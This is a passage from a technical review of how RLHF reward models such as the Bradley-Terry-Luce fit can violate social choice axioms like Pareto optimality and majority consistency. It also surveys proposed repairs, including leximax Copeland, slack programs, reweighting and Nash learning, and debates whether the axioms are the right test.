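The only weights that produce these rewards are (−1, −1), which penalise both accuracy and brevity, although no voter dislikes either. This can happen because, in these three answers, more accuracy always comes with a larger loss of brevity, so a penalty on brevity alone is enough to reproduce the majority's ranking. A new answer with features (1, 1) is better than the first on both criteria, but its reward is −2.

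For a polynomial reward of degree d, Hollender and Kraiczy use d(d + 1) + 2 answers. Two of them are nearly identical, and both voters prefer the same one, but the voters disagree about every other pair. The researchers place the answers so that if the near-identical pair coincided, the simple reward −x − y, where x and y are the two features, would achieve the lowest loss possible even if each answer could be scored freely, so a more complicated polynomial could do no better.

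The construction must also rule out any other polynomial that does equally well. Apart from the near-identical pair at the origin, the answers lie on d parallel lines, with d + 1 answers on each. Suppose another polynomial of degree d gives the same rewards as −x − y. The difference between the two is zero at d + 1 points on each line, and a degree-d polynomial with that many zeros on a line is zero along the whole line. The difference is therefore a constant times the product of d factors, one for each line. It is also zero at the origin, which is on none of the lines, so the constant is zero and the two polynomials are the same.

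The fit must therefore be −x − y when the two answers have identical features. If one of them is then made slightly better on both features, the fitted polynomial stays close to −x − y by continuity and gives the better answer a lower reward. This breaks both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. The proof covers BTL and any other loss that is strictly convex, bounded below, differentiable and increasing at zero. The construction requires four answers for a linear reward and 112 for a polynomial of degree 10.

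### Neural networks

Hollender and Kraiczy proved a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of d ReLU units. Each unit outputs zero on one side of a line in the feature plane and rises linearly on the other, and the reward is a weighted sum of these outputs plus a constant. For every fixed width d of at least 2, there is a finite bound on the parameters under which a loss-based rule can fail Pareto optimality. Two features and three voters are again enough.

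The d lines of such a network divide the plane into at most 1 + d + d(d − 1)/2 regions, and the reward is linear in each. The proof builds a target network that achieves the lowest possible loss when the near-identical answers coincide. It then places enough answers on each sloping piece of the target that at least three must fall in the same region of any competing network. Three points that are not on a line determine a linear function, so any network with the same loss must match the target on part of each piece. This uses all d of the competing network's units, so it cannot behave differently near the critical pair. The construction needs 27 answers for a width of 2, 1,683 for a width of 10 and about 1.5 million for a width of 100.

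In both theorems, we choose the size of the model first and then build a dataset on which it reverses a unanimous preference, so no polynomial of fixed degree, and no network of the kind they cover, is safe on every dataset. But for any given dataset, a sufficiently large network could score every training answer independently, and if people compared all the pairs equally often, the fit would respect every unanimous preference among those answers. The theorems therefore don't show that a large reward model reverses unanimous preferences in the data it actually trains on.

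A reward model built from a language model is much larger than these networks and has many layers. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their result extends to networks of any fixed depth and width, and to transformers (the architecture behind current language models) of any fixed size. Their conjecture for deeper networks assumes that the features stay fixed, whereas training a reward model usually changes them. The proofs also concern the exact minimum of the loss, which training a large network may not reach.

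Even if a model could score each training answer independently, those scores would not determine how it ranks new answers. For large networks, it is therefore still unknown whether a fit that matches every unanimous preference in its training data will also match the unanimous preferences voters would have about new answers.

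## Methods that restore the axioms, and what they cost

Developers can recover some of the lost axioms by changing the votes they fit, the rule that combines them, the pairs they compare or the form of the result. Each change either requires information ordinary preference data lack or gives up something the BTL fit provides.

### Fitting majority verdicts

The smallest change is to keep only the majority's choice in each pair and fit the usual BTL loss to those choices. If each answer has its own unconstrained score and the number of voters is odd, this gives the Copeland ranking, which orders answers by their number of majority wins. With an even number of voters, tied pairs drop out of the loss, so some answers have fewer comparisons than others. Xiao and colleagues prove that if every voter supplies a full ranking, this method satisfies Pareto optimality, majority consistency, pairwise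 majority consistency and Condorcet consistency.

Pareto optimality holds for the same reason as under the Borda count. If everyone prefers a to b, then a beats b and every answer that b beats, so a has more wins.

The method discards the size of each majority. In the five-voter example, three voters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a, so a beats b by 3 votes to 2 and b beats c by 5 to 0. Fitting the verdicts with a penalty of α = 0.01 nevertheless gives the same gap, 3.39 points, between a and b as between b and c. The ranking follows the majority, but the gaps reflect the penalty more than the voters' preferences. The fitted model predicts that a beats b 97% of the time, although only 60% of voters prefer a.

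Majority verdicts also need more labels per comparison. If 60% of a population prefers one answer, most of five randomly chosen annotators will prefer the other 32% of the time, even though five labels cost five times as much as one.

Ge and colleagues prove that, with linear rewards, fitting the majority verdicts still guarantees pairwise majority consistency for any nondecreasing loss that can fall below its value for a tie. If some weights produce the majority's ranking, scaling them up brings the loss on every pair arbitrarily close to its lowest possible value. Any other ranking gets at least one pair wrong, and the loss on that pair is at least its value for a tie.

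But this loss doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality, and Ge and colleagues show that no linear rule can if it uses only the majority's preference on each pair. Their proof uses nine answers with four features. For each feature, a specialist answer has 1 on that feature and 0 on the others, and an opposite answer has −1 in place of the 1. The ninth answer, an all-rounder, has 0.2 on every feature. Its reward is at most 0.8 times the largest absolute weight, so some specialist or opposite always gets a higher reward.

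Each of five voters ranks one specialist first, the all-rounder second, the other specialists next and the opposites last. The table shows how many voters put each specialist first in four profiles.

| Profile | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 | Specialist 3 | Specialist 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Ge and colleagues choose the voters' lower preferences so that the majority preference on every pair is the same in all four profiles. A rule that uses only these majority preferences therefore returns the same ranking for all four, and that ranking must place some answer above the all-rounder. If that answer is specialist 3, the ranking contradicts all five voters in the third profile, where nobody ranks specialist 3 first and so everyone prefers the all-rounder to it. The same argument works for the other specialists,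 and every voter in every profile prefers the all-rounder to the opposites.

Fitting majority verdicts therefore satisfies Pareto optimality when scores are unrestricted but can violate it when they are linear. Nasipuri and colleagues cite *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, by Dong, Yu and Poupart, as a study of the tension between restricting the reward and satisfying the axioms.

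### Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality

A linear rule can satisfy both axioms if it also knows which preferences are unanimous. Ge and colleagues constructed one, which they call leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It fills the ranking from the top down:

1. Count how many opponents each answer beats by majority, and list every pair on which all voters agree.
2. Take the answer with the most wins and check whether any linear reward ranks it first while respecting every unanimous preference. If none does, try the answer with the next most wins, and so on.
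3. Fix the first answer that passes in first place.
4. Repeat the check for second place among the remaining answers, keeping first place fixed, and continue to the bottom.

Each check is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. It searches for weights θ such that θ·(x_a − x_b) ≥ 1 for every pair in which a must rank above b, where x_a and x_b are the answers' feature vectors. Answer a must rank above b if the preference for a over b is unanimous, if the places already filled put a above b, or if a is the answer under test and b is still unplaced. The 1 could be any positive number, because multiplying the weights by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking. With 100 answers, the rule needs at most about 5,000 of these programs.

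In the earlier example of three voters, three specialists and an all-rounder, the all-rounder beats three opponents, the first specialist beats two, the second beats one and the third beats none. No linear reward can rank the all-rounder first, so the first specialist takes first place. A linear reward can rank the all-rounder second, so it takes second place. The second and third specialists follow in that order, which makes the final ranking identical to the first voter's.

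Ge and colleagues prove that the rule has four properties:

- It satisfies Pareto optimality, because every linear program includes the unanimous preferences.
- It satisfies pairwise majority consistency, because a feasible majority ranking passes every check.
- It satisfies majority consistency. If more than half the voters rank an answer first, it has the most wins, and those voters' own rankings show that first place is feasible.
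- It satisfies winner monotonicity, meaning that the winner stays first if a voter moves it up. The move can't reduce the winner's wins or increase anyone else's, and any new unanimous preference it creates favours the winner.

For the previous section's six answers, which the BTL fit ranked incorrectly, the rule returns the majority's ranking, with c′ above c. This changes little for the people involved, because both rankings put a first, and a is worth −2 to the minority. In Rawat's simulation of that example, the worst-off group also fared the same under BTL as under the rule he compared it with.

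The guarantees assume that a linear reward could produce each voter's ranking. Suppose length is the only feature and every voter prefers the medium answer to the short and long ones. No linear reward can produce these preferences, so every check fails and the rule returns nothing. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that developers can't test the assumption without collecting complete rankings.

Computing the rule requires knowing only which option the majority prefers in each pair and whether that preference is unanimous, not complete rankings. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these by sampling, or by fitting weights to each voter's comparisons and using the rankings those weights imply. Unanimity is hard to establish by sampling. If 20 randomly chosen annotators agree, up to 14% of the population could still disagree (at 95% confidence). A single careless label can also hide a unanimous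 preference. The rule is better suited to written principles than to crowds of annotators, because the principles are few and a developer can apply each one to every pair.

The rule also violates separability, which the BTL fit satisfies when the scores are unconstrained and every pair is compared equally often. Ge and colleagues give an example with seven answers. In one group of voters, a beats five opponents and b beats four, and in another, a beats six and b beats five. Both groups produce the same ranking, with a first. In the merged group, b beats six opponents and a beats five, so b moves above a.

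Another limitation is that the rule determines only a ranking. Many weight vectors usually produce the same ranking with different gaps between the rewards, and the axioms give no reason to prefer one. A developer who wants to use the rewards in reinforcement learning would have to choose the gaps some other way.

Ge and colleagues also considered a linear version of the Kemeny rule, which picks the feasible ranking that disagrees with the fewest pairwise votes. It satisfies pairwise majority consistency and separability but not Pareto optimality. Requiring it to respect unanimous preferences restores Pareto optimality but breaks separability. The general Kemeny problem is computationally hard, and the only algorithm they give for the linear version checks every ranking.

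### Adding slack to a linear reward

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that a linear reward can produce the voters' rankings. They give each answer c its own correction ε_c, called slack, so that its reward is θ·x_c + ε_c. Their first program finds the smallest total slack that satisfies the axioms:

minimise Σ|ε_c| subject to θ·(x_a − x_b) + ε_a − ε_b ≥ η for every constrained pair,

where η is a small required margin and every weight lies between −1 and 1. The constrained pairs are those in which a majority prefers a to b, which include all the unanimous ones.

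If the majority preferences form a cycle, no rewards can satisfy all of them. In that case, Nasipuri and colleagues order the answers from fewest majority defeats to most and drop the preferences that contradict this order. This never removes a unanimous preference, because if everyone prefers a to b, then a has fewer defeats. It also keeps every preference for a Condorcet winner, because a Condorcet winner has no defeats. The corrected rewards therefore satisfy Pareto optimality, pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency on any data.

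Suppose again that length is the only feature, with values 0, 1 and 2 for a short, a medium and a long answer, and that everyone ranks them medium, long, short. With a margin of 0.1, the program gives length a weight of 0.05 and the medium answer a slack of 0.15. The rewards are 0.2 for medium, 0.1 for long and 0 for short, which matches everyone's ranking.

But slack is set separately for each answer, so an answer written later has none. If the developer keeps only the weight of 0.05, the long answer ranks above the medium one, even though everyone prefers the medium one. Minimising the slack also doesn't minimise the number of reversed preferences. In one of the paper's examples, the weight that needs the least slack reverses four of a single voter's six preferences, while a weight of the opposite sign reverses only two.

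A second program therefore also penalises the linear part's own errors by adding, for each constrained pair, λ times the amount by which θ·(x_a − x_b) falls short of η. Raising λ lowers the total shortfall and raises the slack up to a limit. The shortfall is a hinge loss on the majority's verdicts, so when λ is large, this program comes close to the method of fitting majority verdicts.

The linear part therefore has the weakness that Ge and colleagues identified. The program treats unanimous pairs like any other majority pair, so the weights depend only on the majority's verdicts. By the impossibility theorem, such weights must reverse a unanimous preference on some profile. Pareto optimality is guaranteed for the rewards with slack, which exist only for the answers in the data.

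The researchers measured how often such reversals happen using data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project that used a language model to help groups find common ground. For each question, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. The researchers used 500 questions, with 2,000 statements in total, and represented each statement by 768 features from an existing text model. The linear BTL reward reversed 17.51% of the constrained pairs, compared with 1.39% for the linear part of the second slack program. On unanimous pairs, the rates were 2.24% and 0.44%, and on the other majority pairs they were 22.71% and 1.72%.

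These rates come from the same pairs that the researchers used for fitting, and they report no test on held-out questions. Each question has at most six pairs, so the program fits 768 weights to no more than 3,000 pairs and has a lot of room to fit the quirks of particular rankings. Results with fewer features suggest that this matters:

| Features | Unanimous pairs reversed, BTL | Unanimous pairs reversed, slack | All pairs reversed, BTL | All pairs reversed, slack |
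|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8.34% | 9.26% | 25.71% | 23.48% |
| 200 | 6.70% | 8.44% | 24.40% | 22.12% |
| 500 | 3.34% | 5.07% | 20.50% | 13.31% |
| 768 | 2.24% | 0.44% | 17.51% | 1.39% |

The slack method has a large advantage only when there are many features relative to the amount of data. With 500 features or fewer, BTL reversed fewer unanimous pairs. That makes sense, because BTL gives a 5:0 vote more weight than a 3:2 vote, whereas the slack program treats them alike. The additional features may carry real information about the statements, but only a held-out test could distinguish that from overfitting.

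The comparison also disadvantages BTL in two other ways. First, it scores methods by the share of majority preferences they reverse, which the slack program, unlike BTL, is designed to reduce. Second, the researchers limited BTL's weights to between −1 and 1 and stopped its optimiser after at most 100 iterations. A limit on the weights can itself cause BTL to reverse preferences, as in the earlier example with a single voter. Such a limit affects the slack program less, because its required margin was only 0.00001.

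### Choosing which pairs to compare

The repairs described so far change how the votes are combined. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary loss and linear rewards, and ask whether different data would make the fit respect unanimous preferences. The direction of the difference between two answers' feature vectors determines who prefers which answer, and the length of that difference affects how strongly the pair influences the fit.

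They prove that if the differences cover every direction uniformly and all have the same length, any minimum of the loss satisfies Pareto optimality, even for changes that no pair in the data contains. The theorem covers BTL and other convex, nondecreasing losses that are bounded below, differentiable and increasing at zero. It requires at least two voters whose weight vectors point in different directions, since otherwise the loss has no finite minimum.

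The general proof is by contradiction. Suppose some change z to an answer pleases every voter but lowers the fitted reward. Turning the fitted weights towards z, without changing their length, can reduce their angle to every voter's direction. With uniform data, each voter's loss depends only on this angle and the length of the fitted weights. The turn therefore lowers every voter's loss, so the original weights were not optimal.

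For BTL, we can also work out where the fit ends up. If a voter prefers an answer that differs from its rival by z, the loss on that pair is

ln(1 + e^(−θ·z)) = ln(2 cosh(θ·z/2)) − θ·z/2.

The first term is the same for z and −z. Its average over uniform directions depends only on the length of θ and is the same for every voter. The second term depends on the average of the directions the voter likes, which by symmetry points along the voter's own weight vector. So for any length of θ, the total loss is lowest when θ points along the average of the voters' weight vectors, each scaled to length 1. This average is always in the cone that guarantees Pareto optimality.

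In the previous section's counterexample, two thirds of the voters have weights (1, 1) and one third have (−1, 0). Scaling each voter's weights to length 1 and averaging them across voters gives (0.138, 0.471). These weights reward the change (−1, 2), which everyone liked, whereas the six-answer dataset gave weights close to (0.468, 0), which penalised it.

The fitted weights still don't always agree with the majority. The change (1, −0.5) raises the majority's reward by 0.5, but at weights of (0.138, 0.471) it lowers the fitted reward by 0.10. To agree with the majority on every possible change, the fitted weights would have to point along (1, 1), which would give the minority no influence. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that pairwise majority consistency fails in this setting for every strictly convex loss that meets their other conditions.

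The BTL fit can break Pareto optimality even when the directions of the differences are uniform, if their lengths vary with direction. Hollender and Kraiczy give a counterexample with two features and two groups of voters, in which the differences lie on an ellipse. A developer can easily fix this by scaling every difference to length 1 before computing the loss, which leaves the voters' preferences unchanged. The theorem also holds for varying lengths if they have the same distribution in every direction and for every voter.

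Uniform directions are much harder to arrange. A language model's answers don't vary equally along every feature, and with thousands of features there may be no pair of natural answers whose difference points in a given direction. Reweighting can increase the influence of rare directions but can't supply missing ones. Every voter must also judge the full range of directions, but each annotator usually sees a small, different sample. Hollender and Kraiczy have not yet determined how many random comparisons are enough for the guarantee to hold approximately. They suggest checking existing data for imbalances in direction, which a developer could do without collecting new labels.

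### Giving near-copies less weight

Procaccia and colleagues reweight the loss to keep near-copies of an answer from distorting the fit. An answer with many close neighbours gets less weight, so a cluster of similar answers has about as much influence as a single answer.

To see the effect, give each answer x a weight ω_x and multiply the loss on a pair by the weights of both answers. With free scores, the optimum equation for answer a becomes

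Σ_b ω_b p_ab = Σ_b ω_b σ(r_a − r_b),

where p_ab is the share of voters who prefer a to b. The fit now ranks answers by a weighted Borda count, in which beating an opponent with a low weight earns little.

In Procaccia and colleagues' counterexample, adding an exact copy of c moved b ahead of a. If c and its copy each have half the normal weight, the counts of a and b return to their original 1.59 and 1.50, and a stays first.

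The method protects against copies that voters find equally good, but not against copies that everyone can tell apart. In the five-voter example, where c is a slightly worse copy of b, if b and c each have a weight of one half, b still wins with a weighted count of 1.15 to a's 1.10, because every voter ranks b above c. Procaccia and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that similar answers have nearly equal rewards, but two answers that differ only in a corrected date can violate that assumption if their features are nearly the same.

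A developer therefore needs a measure of distance that matches what annotators care about. The reweighting also does not restore majority consistency, because if the answers are far enough apart to have equal weights, the method gives the ordinary Borda ranking.

### Choosing probabilities instead of scores

A language model doesn't have to rank its answers, because it can give different ones with different probabilities. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, treats the choice of these probabilities as a game. Two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the probability that people prefer their policy's answer to the other's. The solution is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Hollender and Kraiczy note that this matches the voting rule maximal lotteries, which Peter Fishburn studied in 1984.

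If a Condorcet winner exists, the policy always chooses it, since any other answer loses to it more than half the time. The policy also never chooses an answer that everyone ranks below some other answer, because switching to the better one would improve its results.

Unlike a ranking, the method can also represent a cycle. In the clone counterexample, 64% prefer a to b, 64% prefer b to c, and 55% prefer c to a. The method gives a and c a probability of 42% each and b 15%. With these probabilities, each answer does equally well against one drawn from the policy. Adding an exact copy of c splits c's 42% between the two copies and leaves a and b unchanged, so copies don't distort the result as they did with BTL.

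To use this method, a developer must train a model that predicts the preference between any two answers, since no single score can represent a cycle. The method produces a policy, not a reward that other systems can reuse. The policy also responds abruptly to small changes in opinion. If 51% prefer the first of two answers, the policy always gives that one, but if two percentage points of the population switch sides, it always gives the other. Penalising departures from the starting model would make this change more gradual.

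Xiao and colleagues object that always giving the majority's answer ignores everyone else. They propose preference matching. If three in five voters prefer one of two answers, the model should give that answer 60% of the time. With more than two answers, the odds that the model gives one answer rather than another must equal the odds that people prefer it to the other. They prove that probabilities meeting this condition exist exactly when the BTL model holds, and the fitted BTL scores then provide them.

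When BTL doesn't hold, a policy can be proportional in several ways. Kim and colleagues proposed one in *Population-proportional preference learning from human feedback* (2025), which Hollender and Kraiczy describe as a step towards proportional alignment. A simple version of the idea gives each answer a probability equal to the share of people who like it best. The table compares this policy with the others for the five voters. The BTL row assumes that β is 1 and that the starting model gives the three answers equally often.

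| Method | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTL scores | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| Maximal lottery | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| In proportion to first choices | 60% | 40% | 0% |

BTL sometimes gives c, although all five voters prefer b to c. The proportional policy never gives c, and it gives both groups of voters some of what they want. It breaks majority consistency by design, since most voters rank a first but the policy gives a only 60% of the time.

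Anonymous comparisons don't always reveal people's first choices. The share of people who like an answer best can't be larger than the share who prefer it to its strongest rival. For the five voters, the upper limits are 60% for a, 40% for b and 0% for c. These add up to 100%, so they must be the exact shares. But in the earlier pair of populations where every comparison split 50:50, the limit is 50% for each answer. First choices are split evenly between a and c in the first population, and between b and c in the second. A method that uses only the pooled comparisons produces the same policy for both populations, so it can't be exactly proportional in both.

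## Whether the axioms are the right test of a reward model

The case for testing reward models by axioms rests on four claims: annotators disagree because they value different things, their judgments should count as votes, the ranking of answers is what matters, and that ranking should follow consistent majorities. Pareto optimality is easier to justify than the majority axioms, because a unanimous preference deserves respect whether people share a value or agree about a fact.

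### Values or errors

Ge and colleagues contrast two explanations for why people disagree. In the first, everyone shares one underlying preference but sometimes misjudges. The task is then to estimate that preference, which the BTL fit does well if the BTL model holds. In the second, people have "legitimate differences of opinion" rooted in their values, so there is no common truth to estimate. Ge and colleagues think the second explanation suits AI alignment better, and that axioms are then the better guide.

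Under the estimation reading, the fit sometimes overrules a majority because it also uses evidence from other comparisons. Suppose the voters in the five-voter example share one true order and sometimes misjudge it. The 3:2 vote for a over b is then weak evidence that a is better, while the 5:0 vote for b over c is strong evidence that b is good, and an estimator should use both.

This defence fails once there are enough data. If the BTL model is true, the better item wins more than half the time, so with unlimited data the majority order and the fitted order are the same. A conflict that persists therefore means the model is false. As voters are added in the same proportions as the five, the evidence against the model grows much faster than the evidence for ranking b above a. With 50 voters, and treating their votes as independent, the votes are 2.1 times as probable under the best BTL scores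 that put b ahead of a as under the best scores that don't, but about 17 million times as probable under the actual vote shares as under any BTL scores.

Agreement rates alone do not show why annotators disagree. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every pair were equally contentious, 84% of annotators would choose one answer in each pair and 16% the other. The 16% could be slips by people who all want the same thing, or the settled view of a minority. Asking the same people to judge the same pairs again would help to distinguish the two. A person's second choice should match their first nearly always if the disagreement reflects settled views, but only 73% of the time, as often as it matches a colleague's, if the disagreement is random error.

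Annotators can also disagree because the text is ambiguous, a cause that *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists alongside differences in interpretation and values. When a prompt asks for the best way to get to Paris, some annotators may take "best" to mean fastest and others cheapest. The best response may be to ask which the user meant, but no way of combining votes on the two existing answers will produce that response.

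Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotations are not preferences. They draw on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions without having an opinion, or formed one on the spot from cues in the wording. They say these problems are common in judgments about values, where the case for axioms is otherwise strongest. In two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

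If the inconsistent annotators had answered at random, removing them would mostly have widened the existing majorities. The reversals fit the team's finding that inconsistent answers lean in particular directions, but they do not show that the filtered verdicts are better. People may be inconsistent because a question is hard for them, and excluding them may exclude the views of a group. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers should check whether annotations are valid before asking how to combine them. Developers can still use the axioms afterwards, but a reward model fitted to invalid annotations can satisfy every axiom and still reflect opinions that nobody holds.

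### Annotators and electorates

Conitzer and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that social choice should guide how developers handle diverse feedback. One argument for this view is that developers cannot avoid settling disagreements in that feedback. Halpern and colleagues point out that fitting one reward to conflicting judgments already settles the conflict, but the training objective hides how. Social choice at least makes the rule explicit, so people can compare it with other rules.

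Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, are more cautious and regard axioms as only one of several useful tools. They describe how preference data differ from an election:

| | Election | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed, finite list | Unlimited prompts and answers, of which annotators see a sample |
| Participants | A fixed set of voters | Raters who may not represent the public |
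| Ballots | Often a full ranking | A few pairwise choices from each person |
| Result | One or more winners | A score for any answer, including new ones |

A method can satisfy every axiom for its annotators and still serve users badly. If 60% of annotators prefer answer a to answer b but 60% of users prefer b, following the annotators' majority gives most users the answer they like less. Developers can recruit a more representative sample, or weight the existing one as pollsters do, but they still need a rule for combining the annotators' votes.

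Annotators also often work from a developer's instructions. If they are told to choose the more harmless answer, an annotator who picks the other one may have misapplied the instruction, and such a mistake should not count as a vote. The voting analogy works better when the instructions leave room for personal judgment, or when the comparisons come from users choosing for themselves.

Because reward models score new answers, Dai and Fleisig restate the axioms to cover answers and voters that are not in the training data. They also add a margin ε. If every voter's reward for a exceeds their reward for b by more than ε, the fitted reward must do the same. Reversals between near-copies, such as c and c′ in the earlier six-answer example, which differ by 0.01 for every voter, are therefore allowed. The reversal on the new answer (−1, 2) is still a violation, because every voter puts that answer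 a full point above c. But checking the margin requires knowing the size of the voters' rewards, and their rankings give only the order.

Dai and Fleisig's version of Condorcet consistency departs further from the original. It requires the fit to rank a above b whenever a's average reward exceeds b's by more than ε. This average can conflict with the majority preference they say it captures. If 60% of voters prefer a by one point and 40% prefer b by three, the majority prefers a, but b's average reward is 0.6 points higher.

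They also doubt that majority consistency has a clear equivalent in reward modelling, because the aim is not to choose a single winner. But best-of-N sampling does choose a single winner for every prompt, so the axiom applies there much as it does in an election.

### Written principles as voters

Hollender and Kraiczy suggest treating written principles as the voters. Anthropic has asked annotators to judge answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and its later method, Constitutional AI, guides the comparisons with written principles. If the principles are the voters, a reward model that violates Pareto can give a higher reward to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than the alternative, and it is hard to think of a reason to want that.

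Unanimity is also more common among a few principles than among many people. If each voter independently favours the better of two answers 95% of the time, three voters all favour it 86% of the time, but a hundred do so only 0.6% of the time. Pareto optimality therefore constrains a reward model built on three principles much more often than one built on a hundred annotators.

The majority axioms are less convincing when applied to principles instead of people. An answer that is slightly more helpful and slightly more honest but far more dangerous would win by two votes to one. A developer could also change the result by splitting helpfulness into relevance, clarity and completeness, which would have three votes against two for honesty and harmlessness. Using principles also doesn't remove the disagreement between people. As Halpern and colleagues note, a constitution itself combines people's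 views about which principles to include, and someone must still decide what to do when the principles conflict.

When the voters are principles, developers also have a simpler way to respect unanimity than the repairs social choice theorists have proposed. They can fit a separate reward for each principle and add the rewards with positive weights. If every reward ranks a above b, the sum does too, whatever the form of the model. The reversals in the BTL fit arise because developers pool the comparisons before fitting. Separate rewards need labels that record which principle each judgment applies to, and each reward can still make mistakes on new answers.

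### A ranking or a set of probabilities

A language model gives each answer a probability, so a good ranking may not be the right goal. Xiao and colleagues propose judging the probabilities directly. They give each answer a probability proportional to e^r, where r is its fitted reward, and ask which criteria these probabilities meet.

RLHF meets the preference matching criterion, which applies only when the BTL model holds. It also meets preference equivalence, which requires equal probabilities for answers in symmetrical positions. For example, in a Condorcet cycle among three equal groups, each answer should get a probability of one third.

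Group preference matching applies even when the BTL model does not fit all the voters together. It divides them into groups that each fit the model exactly, finds the matching probabilities for each group, and averages them in proportion to the groups' sizes. For the five voters, this gives 60% for a and 40% for b, the same as the policy that sets probabilities in proportion to first choices. RLHF fails the criterion because the BTL scores give b the largest share.

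Xiao and colleagues state that this average does not depend on how the voters are divided, but one of the earlier populations is a counterexample. Half its voters rank the answers a, b, c and half rank them c, b, a. Every pair splits 50:50, so the whole population fits the BTL model with equal scores, and each answer should get one third. If we treat the halves as separate groups, a and c should get half each and b nothing. The criterion therefore needs a rule for choosing the groups. Xiao and colleagues suggest approximating the average by the share of voters who rank each answer first, which amounts to treating every voter as a group. In this population, that rule conflicts with ordinary preference matching, which requires one third each.

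Even where RLHF satisfies preference matching, that result applies only to the fitted rewards, so the trained model usually won't satisfy it. In the earlier 60:40 example, reinforcement learning with β at 0.1 made the majority's answer about 58 times as likely as the other.

Matching is also a poor goal when the disagreement is about facts. If 10% of annotators preferred the answer that named Jacob Zuma as president of South Africa, nobody would want the model to name him 10% of the time. Matching makes sense only for prompts with several acceptable answers, and a developer would have to identify those prompts first.

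The ranking still matters for a model that samples its answers, because training shifts the odds towards whichever of two answers has the higher reward. If the reward model reverses a unanimous preference, training shifts the odds towards the answer everyone likes less.

But a correct ranking does not guarantee a good policy. Suppose the starting model gives the worse of two answers ten times as often as the better one, and the reward model scores the better one 0.1 points higher. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the better answer by 2.7, so the model still gives the worse one 3.7 times as often.

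### Majorities and breadth of support

In the five-voter example, pairwise majority consistency puts a first, while the Borda count puts b first because b has broader support. Which result serves the voters better depends on how much they like their second choice. Suppose each voter values their first choice at 1, their second at u and their last at 0. The average value is 0.6 for a and 0.4 + 0.6u for b, so b has the higher average when u is above one third.

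Borda uses an answer's position in each ranking as a rough measure of how strongly the voter feels about it. When the values are evenly spaced, as they are here if u is 0.5, Borda ranks answers exactly by their average value. The majority axiom does not use this information, so a narrow majority with a mild preference can overrule a large minority with a strong one.

However, as the clone examples showed, the positions depend on which other answers are in the data, and developers control which answers annotators see. A majority vote between a and b doesn't depend on the other answers. Borda also doesn't protect minorities when there are only two answers, since it then agrees with the majority. The same reward model scores every prompt, so a group that makes up 40% of annotators and consistently disagrees with the rest could lose every such comparison.

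### Average utility as an alternative test

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, judge methods by how well off people are on average. A method's distortion is the average utility of the best possible policy divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that people could get half the average utility that was possible.

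Their model covers one prompt at a time. As in the earlier bound for the Borda winner, values lie between 0 and 1, and people choose one answer over another with probability σ(ηd), where d is the first answer's value minus the second's. A larger η therefore means more reliable choices. If people choose a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, η is ln 99, or about 4.6. The method has unlimited comparisons, and in the basic model both answers in each pair come independently from one fixed distribution.

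If each person makes only one comparison and there are many answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is about 2.34 when η is 4.6. An example with the same η shows why. Suppose 18.7% of people value a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The small group nearly always chooses a, and the large group chooses against it 61% of the time, so a wins half its comparisons with every other answer. All the other pairs are also 50:50. The comparisons give no hint that a is special, yet its average value is 0.187, compared with 0.081 for the others.

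The loss occurs because the logistic curve flattens. A person who cares ten times as much about an answer is more likely to choose it, but not by enough to offset the difference in numbers. D is the slope of the curve at zero divided by its average slope from zero to η.

The table gives the bounds for reward modelling with BTL and for Nash learning from human feedback, the game between policies described in the previous section.

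| Method | Distortion with no limit on how far training moves the model | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| BTL reward | At least about η for large η, at most D² | Can grow exponentially with η |
| Nash learning | D | At most D |

When η is 4.6, D² is 5.5, so Nash learning achieves at least 43% of the best possible average utility without a limit, and BTL at least 18%. Nash learning always chooses a Condorcet winner if there is one, so the method with the better guarantee on average utility also follows majorities. The distortion results therefore do not support Borda over majority rule, although they replace the axioms as a test.

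The exponential bound comes from cases in which the compared answers differ greatly from those the starting model writes. Suppose 96% of people value answer c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0, while 4% value b at 1 and the others at 0. About 70% of people's choices favour a over b, but b beats c 4.9% of the time and a beats c 4.6% of the time. If c appears in the comparisons 200 times as often as a or b, this small difference makes the fitted model rank b above a. If the starting model almost never writes c and training may not move it far, training pushes it towards b over a, even though b has an average value of 0.04, compared with 0.21 for a.

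In practice, the compared answers often come from the starting model, and Gölz and colleagues have not determined how bad the distortion can be in that case. They show that BTL's distortion has no upper limit if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently. They are therefore concerned about Chatbot Arena, which deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

Average utility can also conflict with the majority axioms. If the group that loves answer a shrinks from 18.7% to 18%, that answer narrowly loses a majority vote against every other answer. Most voting theorists would want a rule to avoid such an answer, and both Borda and Nash learning do. Yet its average value is more than twice that of any other answer. Gölz and colleagues use this kind of example to extend their lower bound to the case where each person makes several comparisons. The extended bound applies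 to every method that rarely or never chooses an answer that loses to all the others by majority.

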